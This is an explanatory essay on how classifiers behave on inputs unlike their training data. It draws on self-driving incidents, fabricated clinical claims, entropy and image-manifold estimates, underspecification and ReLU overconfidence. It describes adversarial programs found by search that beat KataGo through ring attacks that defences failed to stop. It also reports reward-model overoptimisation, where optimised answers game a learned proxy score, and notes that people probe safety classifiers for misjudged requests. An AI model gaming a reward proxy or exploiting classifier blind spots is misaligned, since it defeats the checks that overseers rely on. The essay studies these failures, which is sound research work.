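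Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation that its choice is safe. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage had also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

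The software could handle a single dark traffic light, but thousands at the same time caused trouble. Waymo notes that asking a person about doubtful cases had worked in smaller outages, but it failed when the doubtful cases all came at once. The formula for expected harm can't represent the resulting queue because it has a separate term for each input. The learning guarantee assumes that cases arrive independently, but when one street loses power, the next one probably has too. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can act more decisively.

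Unusual conditions can also occur together. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* relays the company's account of a crash on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Then passing traffic hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Testers who tried hand signals, blocked views and hidden vehicles one at a time could have missed this failure.

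A larger fleet encounters more of these combinations. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so a scene that comes up once in 10 million trips will happen about every 20 weeks, while a small test fleet might never encounter it.

### Mistaken and meaningless inputs

People also give classifiers inputs that don't describe anything real. Mycin, the medical program in the story of the dead patient, could reject a word that wasn't among its permitted answers. A language model that reads clinical notes accepts any text, so the name of an invented disease is as valid an input as the name of a real one.

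*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, who tested 20 such models with 3.4 million prompts. They used real hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 clinician-approved scenarios. Existing safety filters could not reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones when both were in familiar clinical language.

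Someone who cares only about inputs met in use can fairly reply that the harm in a hospital depends on how often fabricated claims turn up in the notes a model reads, which a test of this kind doesn't measure. Misspelt names and text pasted into the wrong record are presumably much more common than imaginary diseases, and a model may handle them better. But the test does show that a hospital can't count on safety filters to catch nonsense in those notes.

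### Opponents who search for mistakes

An opponent can make a rare input common. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to estimate which player will win from a given position, so part of it is in effect a classifier. The network learned from games KataGo played against itself. KataGo also searches ahead before each move.

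In ordinary play, KataGo is far stronger than any person. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match, he said beating AI in an even game was currently impossible (International Business Times Australia, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

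The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then blocked this strategy with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and trained another attacker. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger in time.

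The second attacker won 95.7 per cent of its games against the protected version of KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. That much search makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker also won 72 per cent of its games against the original version searching 10 million positions. Yet the attackers played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. The ring attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

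*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to add ring positions to KataGo's training games. The second put another version of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's type had caused the weakness by judging groups from local patterns. All three defences failed against newly trained attackers.

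| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, with the rule on passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo in 2022, without that rule | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on known attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of its games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Most successful attacks still used rings, in sizes and arrangements that look almost the same to a human player. The defended programs had encountered many rings, but what they learned did not carry over to the next variant.

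Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely form such rings, and so never learn to judge them. If so, its region of experience consists of games between strong, similar players. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), which uses KataGo to measure other players' mistakes, still lists as a limitation that certain arrangements of stones can systematically mislead such networks.

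Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. KataGo's adversarially trained version never lost to the original ring attacker. Training can therefore cover strange positions. If opponents kept playing the same odd positions, those positions would become part of the distribution, and the learning guarantee would cover them. The guarantee fails because the attacker looks for new positions after the defender has finished learning. Similarly, people who want to misuse an AI system search for requests that its safety classifiers will misjudge.

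### Optimising against a learned reward

A search can find a classifier's mistakes even if nobody intends it to. Developers train language models partly by adjusting them to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a network that has learned from people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimize too much for this score.

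Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of its choices. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score, either by best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself in small steps. They checked the resulting answers against the gold score.

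They needed a measure of how far the optimised answers had moved from the original ones. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and they wrote d for its square root. For best-of-n, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives d = 2.43, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 3.16. They found that the gold score R, measured from the original model's average, follows

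best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. At first the answers really do improve. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. With reinforcement learning, the gain runs out at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The proxy's score goes on rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, and it held.

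Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that leave the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy would learn to reward length, and optimisation would then produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Their reason for this attribution is that ordinary noise in the proxy would not explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the true score plus a well-behaved random error, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the true score on average, just by less than the proxy predicts. Their experiments did not isolate departure from the training distribution as the cause, but did show that β shrinks as the reward model gets larger, which would make sense if larger models stay accurate further from their training data.

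Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. The true score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent.

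Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the amount of training data affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL that the developer allows, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

They tested the part of the formula that concerns data, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and √ln M accounted for about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gain. With the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well. Either way, the peak gain grows slowly with more data. If √ln M alone set the gain, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. Allowing K to grow faster than ln M risks overoptimisation.

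Their proof resembles Colomb's argument. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. In their mathematical model, each answer's quality is independent of the others', so the comparisons give no information about answers outside that set, and choosing one of those answers brings no gain on average. Real answers share structure, which is why reward models can work on new questions. The mathematical model represents this structure only crudely, so its good fit is some evidence that the structure helps a reward model with new questions less than one might hope.

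Developers can partly restore the premise by collecting new judgements on the optimised model's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd × ln k to the final gold score. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

### What selects the inputs

The premise that inputs stay in the region holds best when their source is passive and stable. A patient's hormone levels don't depend on the program that interprets them, and a laboratory sees similar patients from year to year. If a new ward or instrument changes the mix, the laboratory can probably detect this by checking a random sample of recent cases. The blackout also came from a passive source, but not a stable one, and checking a sample from the week before would have given no warning.

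The premise fails when inputs are selected by the classifier's own output. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000, which would barely show up in a normal test. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, can make any answer at most n times as likely as before, so k = n in the limit on the error. With ten candidates, the chance of selecting an overrated answer is at most 0.1 per cent. With 60,000, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one candidate is overrated, and its inflated score makes it more likely to be selected. If an opponent can submit any input, k has no upper limit.

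*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that a reward model has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation will lead to, as well as on the existing labels. People can also change their inputs in response to a classifier. Applicants may not know at first that a program is sorting their job applications, but once they find out, some of them will tailor their applications to it.

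## How small the region of real cases is

Colomb's argument starts from the premise that real cases fill only a tiny part of the attribute space. His thyroid records support this for one system with 34 variables. Text and photographs have far larger input spaces, and in every estimate real examples fill a minute share of them. But the size of that share is a poor guide to how hard a classifier's task is.

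### Guessing the next letter

English can be written with 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a space. If all 27 were equally likely at every position, each would carry about 4.75 bits (log₂27). There are about 2⁴⁷⁵ possible strings of 100 symbols, and almost all are gibberish.

Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, estimated the entropy of English, which is the average number of binary digits per letter in the most efficient possible code. Taking only letter frequencies into account lowers the estimate from 4.75 bits to 4.03, because E is common and Z is rare. Taking the previous letter into account as well lowers it to 3.32, and the previous two letters to about 3.1.

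Frequency tables could not go much further, so Shannon relied on what a reader of English already knows. His subject saw a passage up to some point and guessed the next letter until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times. A second person who thought in exactly the same way could rebuild the passage from the numbers of guesses, so those numbers contain all the information in the text. Most of them are 1s, which makes them easy to compress. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, then

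sum of i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ − sum of qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ

With about 100 letters of context, the subject's first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the lower and upper limits on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon summarises this as roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, about 2¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 2⁴⁷⁵ possible strings of 100 letters are plausible English, or about one in 10¹¹³.

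The exponent in 2¹⁰⁰ is rough because one bit per letter assumes that the reader knows the preceding text, and the opening letters of a passage are harder to guess. Shannon's limits add up to between 23 and 37 bits for the first 15 letters. So 2¹⁰⁰ is closer to the number of ways a familiar text could continue for 100 letters, and there are more passages that start from nothing. But even at two bits per letter, only one string in 10⁸³ would be plausible.

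Language models now do the same task. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each possible next token a probability. A token that was given a probability of one eighth takes three bits to encode. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four models on web text and got results within Shannon's limits at 100 characters. The number of bits per character kept falling as the models were given more of a text, up to about 10,000 characters, although it seemed to level off for poetry. These figures are upper limits on the entropy, since a better model might predict the text more accurately.

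### The typical set

The method for turning bits per letter into a number of plausible strings comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. In 100 tosses, it has about a 94 per cent chance of landing heads between 85 and 95 times, yet only about one in four trillion of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences has that many heads.

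In general, if a sequence has n symbols, each with an entropy of H bits, then for large n nearly all the probability falls on a typical set of about 2^(nH) sequences, each with a probability near 2^(−nH). The coin's entropy is 0.47 bits, so its typical set grows like 2^(0.47n), while the number of possible sequences grows like 2ⁿ. The typical set's share of all possible sequences therefore shrinks exponentially as n grows. The same happens with English, whose letters also carry less information than the alphabet allows.

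A typical sequence need not be a likely one. The most probable sequence of the 100 tosses is all heads, which happens about once in 38,000 attempts and is not typical. The typical set also leaves out some sequences that do occur, such as those with 80 heads or fewer, which turn up about once in 500 attempts. Defining a region of experience by the typical set would therefore exclude the rare cases, where mistakes may do the most harm.

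### The manifold hypothesis

Researchers who study images usually count directions of variation instead of bits. A wire bent through a room has one dimension, even though each point on it has three coordinates. According to the manifold hypothesis, photographs likewise lie on or near a smooth surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than a photograph has pixel values.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two textbook arguments that real images lie on a smooth surface filling only a small part of the space of possible images. The first is that every photograph has close neighbours, which can be made by slightly changing its brightness or contrast. The second is that random pixels hardly ever form a picture, which shows that the region is small but gives no reason to think it is a smooth surface.

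To estimate the dimension, Pope and colleagues looked at the distances between images. On a wire, doubling the distance from a point takes in twice as many neighbours; on a sheet, four times as many; and in d dimensions, 2ᵈ times as many. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) links this rate of growth, in ever smaller neighbourhoods, to an exact definition of the dimension around a point. When d is large, most of the neighbours are at nearly the same distance. If Tⱼ is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

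d ≈ (k − 1) / (ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁))

With three neighbours at distances 8, 9 and 10, the formula gives a dimension of about 6. At distances 9.5, 9.8 and 10, it gives 28. Pope and colleagues combined the estimates for all the images in a collection by averaging their inverses.

| Collection | Values per image | Estimated dimension (3 to 20 neighbours) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 |
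| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 to 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

They tested the method on artificial pictures of dogs, made by a program that turns 128 numbers into an image. When they fixed all but ten of the numbers, the pictures could vary in at most ten directions, and the estimates settled near ten. The method did worse when more numbers could vary. With 10,000 pictures, it estimated between 20 and 32 dimensions whether 64 or 128 of the numbers could vary. In another test, they added random noise with 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10 images, and the estimate rose only to between 136 and 197.

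The likely cause is a shortage of images. Halving the typical distance between neighbours in 43 dimensions takes 2⁴³, or about nine trillion, times as many images. Without close neighbours, the formula measures the broad shape of the collection and misses its finer variation. Other methods give CIFAR-10 anywhere from 7 to 96 dimensions. The figures in the table are best read as minimums, but even if ImageNet's were ten times higher, it would still be far below the number of pixel values. Salvatore and colleagues used the two nearest neighbours to get a figure of about 45 dimensions for photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, which is also a minimum.

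Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, use a diffusion model instead of comparing neighbours. This is a network that makes images by removing noise in steps, and so learns how likely each image is at every level of noise. Noise pushes points off the surface, and thins them out more when more directions lead away from it. For points along a wire in a room, halving the noise makes them four times as dense at the wire, because two of the three directions lead away from it. If an image has D values and the surface has d dimensions, halving the noise multiplies the density by 2^(D−d), so they can work out d. Their estimates for images are higher than those of Pope and colleagues, but they change with the type of network, so they are more useful for ranking images by complexity than for settling the true dimension.

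In *The Blueprints of Intelligence*, Di Santi (2026) claims more broadly that signals from physical systems such as hearts and batteries fill compact regions that a few samples reveal. As evidence, Di Santi reports that the largest distance from a reference signal soon stops growing as samples accumulate. Pure noise would probably pass this test too, because random points in many dimensions are all about the same distance from any reference. The test therefore gives little indication of how small a region is.

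### Several surfaces, or none

*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) proposes that image collections lie on separate surfaces with different dimensions. A single surface would have the same dimension everywhere, which seems unlikely for photographs. A handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a 1, which suggests that its surface has a higher dimension. A gradual change from a 2 to an 8 passes through shapes that are neither digit, which suggests that their surfaces are separate.

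Brown and colleagues tested for gaps between classes with image generators that can't leave gaps in what they draw. Such a generator turns random numbers into pictures by a continuous function, so if it draws both 2s and 8s, it must also draw shapes in between. They compared one generator for a whole collection with a separate generator for each class, using the same total computing power. Separate generators reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures from 19.1 to 13.5 for MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 for CIFAR-10. Splitting the images at random instead of by class made both scores worse. The method failed on CIFAR-100, perhaps because its 100 classes have only 500 training images each. Estimated dimensions also differed between classes in every collection except SVHN.

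If Brown and colleagues are right, unreal inputs lie in the middle of the data as well as far away from it. A filter that accepted every blend of known images would let through those in the middle.

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate the probability of ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Under its estimates, encoding a picture would take an average of 3.36 bits per pixel value, compared with the 8 bits that each value takes up uncompressed. Over the 12,288 values in a picture, that makes about 41,000 bits instead of 98,304, so a count like Shannon's would make about one in 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible images plausible. Choices such as how to shrink the pictures can change the average by half a bit or more per value, but plausible images would still be a tiny fraction of possible images.

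But Guth and colleagues found that the typical-set account doesn't describe images well. The probabilities of real photographs spread over a very wide range instead of clustering around one value. Densely textured images each have a low probability, but there are vastly more of them than of images with large plain areas. The number of directions in which an image can vary also depends on its content and on the size of the neighbourhood examined. Some images could vary in every direction, while others could vary in fewer, even when the changes were too small for a digital image to record. Two networks trained on separate sets of photographs gave almost identical probabilities, so these results are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

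Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on language models' embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. For each token, they counted how many others lay within a given distance, then increased the distance. When count is plotted against distance on logarithmic scales, points on a smooth surface give a straight line whose slope is the surface's dimension. A clear change of slope is evidence against such a surface.

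They tested four open models and rejected the hypothesis at between 33 and 68 tokens in each. The estimated local dimension also varied greatly. In GPT-2, at short distances, it was 20 or less for a quarter of tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. Some of the irregular tokens form words with more than one role, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb.

The irregular tokens make up only about 0.1 per cent of each vocabulary, but a surface has to be smooth everywhere, so a few clear exceptions refute the hypothesis. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a surface with very sharp bends could produce the same result. They expect models to respond less consistently to prompts containing these tokens, but leave testing this to future work. Their finding also covers only a model's vocabulary, all of which people use. The set of token sequences is far larger, and nobody would write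 most of them, so plausible English can still be a tiny share of it, whatever shape the embeddings have.

### Small shares of very large spaces

Plausible passages of 100 characters make up only one in 10¹¹³ of the possible strings, but there are still about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, of them, too many for a training set to cover. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, one of the models Scheibner and colleagues used, on 36 trillion tokens. At 4.7 characters per token, Qwen3's average for English web text, that is about 170 trillion characters, which contain at most 170 trillion different passages of 100 characters. The plausible passages outnumber these by about seven quadrillion to one. Even at Shannon's lower limit of 0.6 bits per letter, fewer than one plausible passage in 6,000 could have been in the training data.

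Images lead to the same conclusion. If photographs varied in only 43 directions, with ten distinguishable steps in each, there would be 10⁴³ different photographs, whereas ImageNet has just over a million for training. Among thyroid patients, however, some combinations of results came up more than 100 times in a year. A laboratory's classifier can therefore receive many of the same cases again, which almost never happens with a classifier for text or photographs.

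Keeping a classifier inside the region of real cases therefore doesn't keep it near cases it has seen, so it still has to generalise. A low dimension only partly explains how it can. Pope and colleagues cite theorems in which the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, yet networks often learn from a few hundred or thousand images per class. Guth and colleagues' two networks also came to agree after far fewer images than such worst-case results would require, so photographs must have structure beyond their low dimension.

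### How the encoding changes the share

The share also depends on how people encode the inputs. The table uses the same figure throughout for the information in English, one bit per character, and varies only the encoding.

| Encoding of 100 characters of English | Possible inputs | Plausible share |
|---|---|---|
| 26 letters and a space | 2⁴⁷⁵ | 2⁻³⁷⁵ |
| 93 characters, with capitals and punctuation | 2⁶⁵⁴ | 2⁻⁵⁵⁴ |
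| About 21 tokens from a list of 100,278 | 2³⁴⁷ | 2⁻²⁴⁷ |
| An ideal code | 2¹⁰⁰ | nearly all |

An ideal code uses no digits to represent strings that nobody would write, so almost every input it allows is plausible. The other encodings represent the same texts and give a classifier the same task.

Enlarging a picture has a similar effect. If each pixel of a 32 by 32 image becomes a block of four identical pixels, the image takes 98,304 bits instead of 24,576. The number of possible pictures stays the same, but their share of the input space falls by a factor of 2⁷³⁷²⁸. Pope and colleagues tested whether this makes learning harder. They resized artificial pictures of two dog breeds to widths from 16 to 256 pixels, and networks needed about the same number of examples to tell the breeds apart at each size. When they kept the size fixed and let the pictures vary in more directions, the networks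 needed more examples.

Extra variables can also shrink the share of the attribute space that real patients occupy. A second column for the patient's sex, which always matches the first, doubles the space and halves the share. An irrelevant variable that can take any value regardless of the others enlarges the space and the region of real cases equally, so the true share stays the same, but the share that a sample covers still falls. If Colomb's laboratory had also recorded ten unrelated yes-or-no facts, the space would have grown 1,024 times, while the number of distinct cases among the 9,805 could have grown at most 2.5 times. The observed share would have fallen by a factor of at least 400.

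The region's size in bits is therefore more informative than its share of the space. Copying a column or enlarging a picture doesn't change the size in bits, and that size limits how many different cases a classifier has to get right.

The rest of the space still matters, because users and attackers can submit whatever the encoding allows. A clerk can enter different sexes in the two columns. An attacker who uploads an enlarged picture can change each pixel in a block separately, and so has 12,288 values to adjust instead of 3,072.

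Designers can remove some of this freedom when they know exactly which values are redundant. A form can fill in the second column automatically, and a program can shrink every picture to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, so that changes that cancel out within a block have no effect. Removing all the redundancy from English or from photographs would require a perfect predictor of each, so practical classifiers will still accept inputs that no real source would supply.

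## What classifiers output on the rest of the space

Nobody chooses what a classifier returns for inputs that no real source would supply. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss over only the training cases, where loss measures how badly an output fits its label. The network's outputs on other inputs depend on its design and on chance details of training.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

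D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which controls the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on another image collection.

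They then gave the networks harder pictures, some artificially damaged and some from ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
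| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would be about half a point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Scores on ordinary images were of little or no use in predicting which copies would do best on damaged images. Models with similar average scores can also classify individual pictures differently. On average, two ResNets chose different classes for 51 per cent of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25 per cent of ordinary pictures from the same classes.

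This variation comes from underspecification. The copies' different rules fit the training data equally well, and the random seed determines which rule each copy learns. Misleading training data should instead give every copy the same fault. For example, D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict cancer in the training photographs, so any network trained on them should learn to use it.

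D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a system designed for clinics. They trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs from four types of camera. Two of the copies gave almost equally trustworthy probabilities for those cameras, but clearly differed in how trustworthy their probabilities were for a fifth type, which they had not been trained on. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 287 test images from the new camera.

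*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification by how many different models someone can train under set constraints. It concludes that fitting the data doesn't guarantee good results out of distribution, and that developers need to add information about the task. The no-free-lunch theorem leads to the same conclusion, but these experiments show the problem also affects networks in practical use, on pictures that people can still recognise.

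### Confidence far from the training data

Although networks differ from one another away from their training data, a large family of them has one behaviour in common. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and many standard networks consist of layers of such units. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost any classifier of this kind becomes as confident as you like if an input moves far enough in almost any direction. The proof has three steps:

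1. Once it is settled which units output zero, the rest of the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights. Each logit is then an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The inputs that switch the same units on and off lie in a region with flat sides, and there are finitely many such regions.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it. After a finite number of crossings, it stays in a single region for ever.
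3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ holds the weights for that class and aₖ is its constant. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of all the others at a steady rate, and the softmax turns the growing gap into a confidence that approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region, a condition that a trained network would almost always meet. Ties are still possible in a few exceptional directions.

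With two classes, the confidence in one class is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is that class's logit minus the other's. Suppose the gap is zero at some point and grows by 0.1 per unit of distance. Confidence is then 50 per cent at the start, 73 per cent after 10 units, 99 per cent after 46 and 99.995 per cent after 100. If the gap started at −5, favouring the other class, confidence would reach each of these levels 50 units later. Dividing the logits by a constant is a common way to make a classifier less confident, but dividing them by 10 would only delay 99 per cent confidence from 46 units to 460.

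Other designs behave differently. A radial-basis network scores each class by adding up terms that fade with distance from the training points:

logit of class k = sum over training points xₗ of αₖₗ × exp(−γ × squared distance from x to xₗ)

Far from all the training points, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the confidence approaches one divided by the number of classes. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away an input must be for this to happen. For two classes, with γ = 1 and weights that differ between the classes by 10 in total, any input more than 2.5 units from every training point gets a confidence between 50 and 51 per cent.

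The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. If they run from 0 to 1, the longest straight line through the space of 32 by 32 colour images is √3,072, or about 55 units. Along that line, a gap that grew by 0.1 per unit could rise by at most 5.5. That would be enough to raise confidence from 50 to 99.6 per cent, but nothing guarantees that the gap will keep growing within the allowed range of pixel values.

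Hein and colleagues therefore tested this in practice by multiplying random images by increasing factors until a network reached 99.9 per cent confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1, which puts about seven in eight pixel values above the permitted maximum. They then reduced these values to the maximum to make the images valid again, and the network's confidence was still above 95 per cent for 99.9 per cent of the images. For three other datasets, this share was between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent.

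The theorem does not apply to some newer designs. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs for each input, keeps the logits within fixed limits. Language models commonly have such a step just before their final layer, and their inputs can't be scaled up because they are tokens from a fixed list. But the limits on the logits can still be wide enough to allow a confidence very close to 1.

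### Attempts to lower it

One remedy is to add noise images to the training data and train the network to assign equal confidence to every class on them. When Hein and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, the average confidence on noise fell from 83 to 10 per cent, the lowest possible with ten classes, and the error rate on test images didn't change. But they could still find images near the noise on which the network's confidence averaged 98.5 per cent. Training on the highest-confidence images they could find near each noise image lowered that average to 11 per cent.

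Even this stronger training barely changed the network's confidence on realistic pictures. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with different classes, was 76 per cent both before and after. The theorem still applied, although the median factor needed for 99.9 per cent confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.

Training a classifier to be uncertain just outside its training data doesn't guarantee that it will be uncertain further away. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained a network to separate two clusters of points on a plane and to be uncertain about points just outside them. The network was still highly confident about many points further away. When they gave the surrounding points their own "reject" class, the network assigned the distant points to it too. They had no proof that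 this would always work.

Two later designs do come with proofs. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, add an estimate of how common inputs like x are in the training data, in(x), and another of how common they are among unrelated images, out(x). With M classes and equal weight on the two sources, the new confidence in class y is

(p(y | x) × in(x) + (1/M) × out(x)) / (in(x) + out(x))

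where p(y | x) is the network's own confidence. Suppose a network with ten classes is 99 per cent confident, but the input is nine times as common among unrelated images as in the training data. The formula then gives (0.99 + 0.9)/10, or 19 per cent. Both estimates are sums of bell curves, and those for unrelated images are wider. Far from everything, out(x) therefore dominates and the confidence falls to 1/M. The method can also guarantee low confidence throughout a ball around a chosen noise image, where a search found highly confident errors in most of the rival methods.

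Rashid and colleagues instead add an extra class whose logit depends on the squares of the network's final features. This logit eventually exceeds ordinary logits, which grow in proportion to distance. For example, if an ordinary logit is 0.1 times the distance and the extra one is 0.001 times its square, the ordinary logit is larger at 50 units (5 versus 2.5), but the extra one is larger at 200 units (40 versus 20). Rashid and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, the extra class has the largest logit far enough out in almost every direction.

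These proofs mostly cover inputs very far from the training data, but the unusual inputs that a classifier receives in practice tend to be much closer. For these closer inputs, both methods depend on the unrelated images that their developers chose as examples.

### Surveys of whole input spaces

In 2015, before the ReLU theorem, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported fooling images, which people can't recognise but networks classify with high confidence. Finding such images proves that they exist, but doesn't show how much of the input space they fill.

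Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, tried to find out what a small network outputs on the rest of its input space. The network distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s with 97.8 per cent accuracy. It takes greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, of which there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, and returns a single logit, negative for 0 and positive for 1.

Picking images at random would reveal only the most common kind. Liu and colleagues adapted a method from physics that records how often it has visited each range of logits and steers towards the ranges it has visited least. Once it visits all ranges about equally, the amount of steering each one needed shows how many images it contains. The program uses the network's gradients to choose which pixels to change, so that it moves between ranges faster. Without gradients, it took 60 million steps, or about ten days, to explore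 logits from −55 to −53. When they tested the method on black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, the results almost exactly matched a full count of all 33.6 million possible images.

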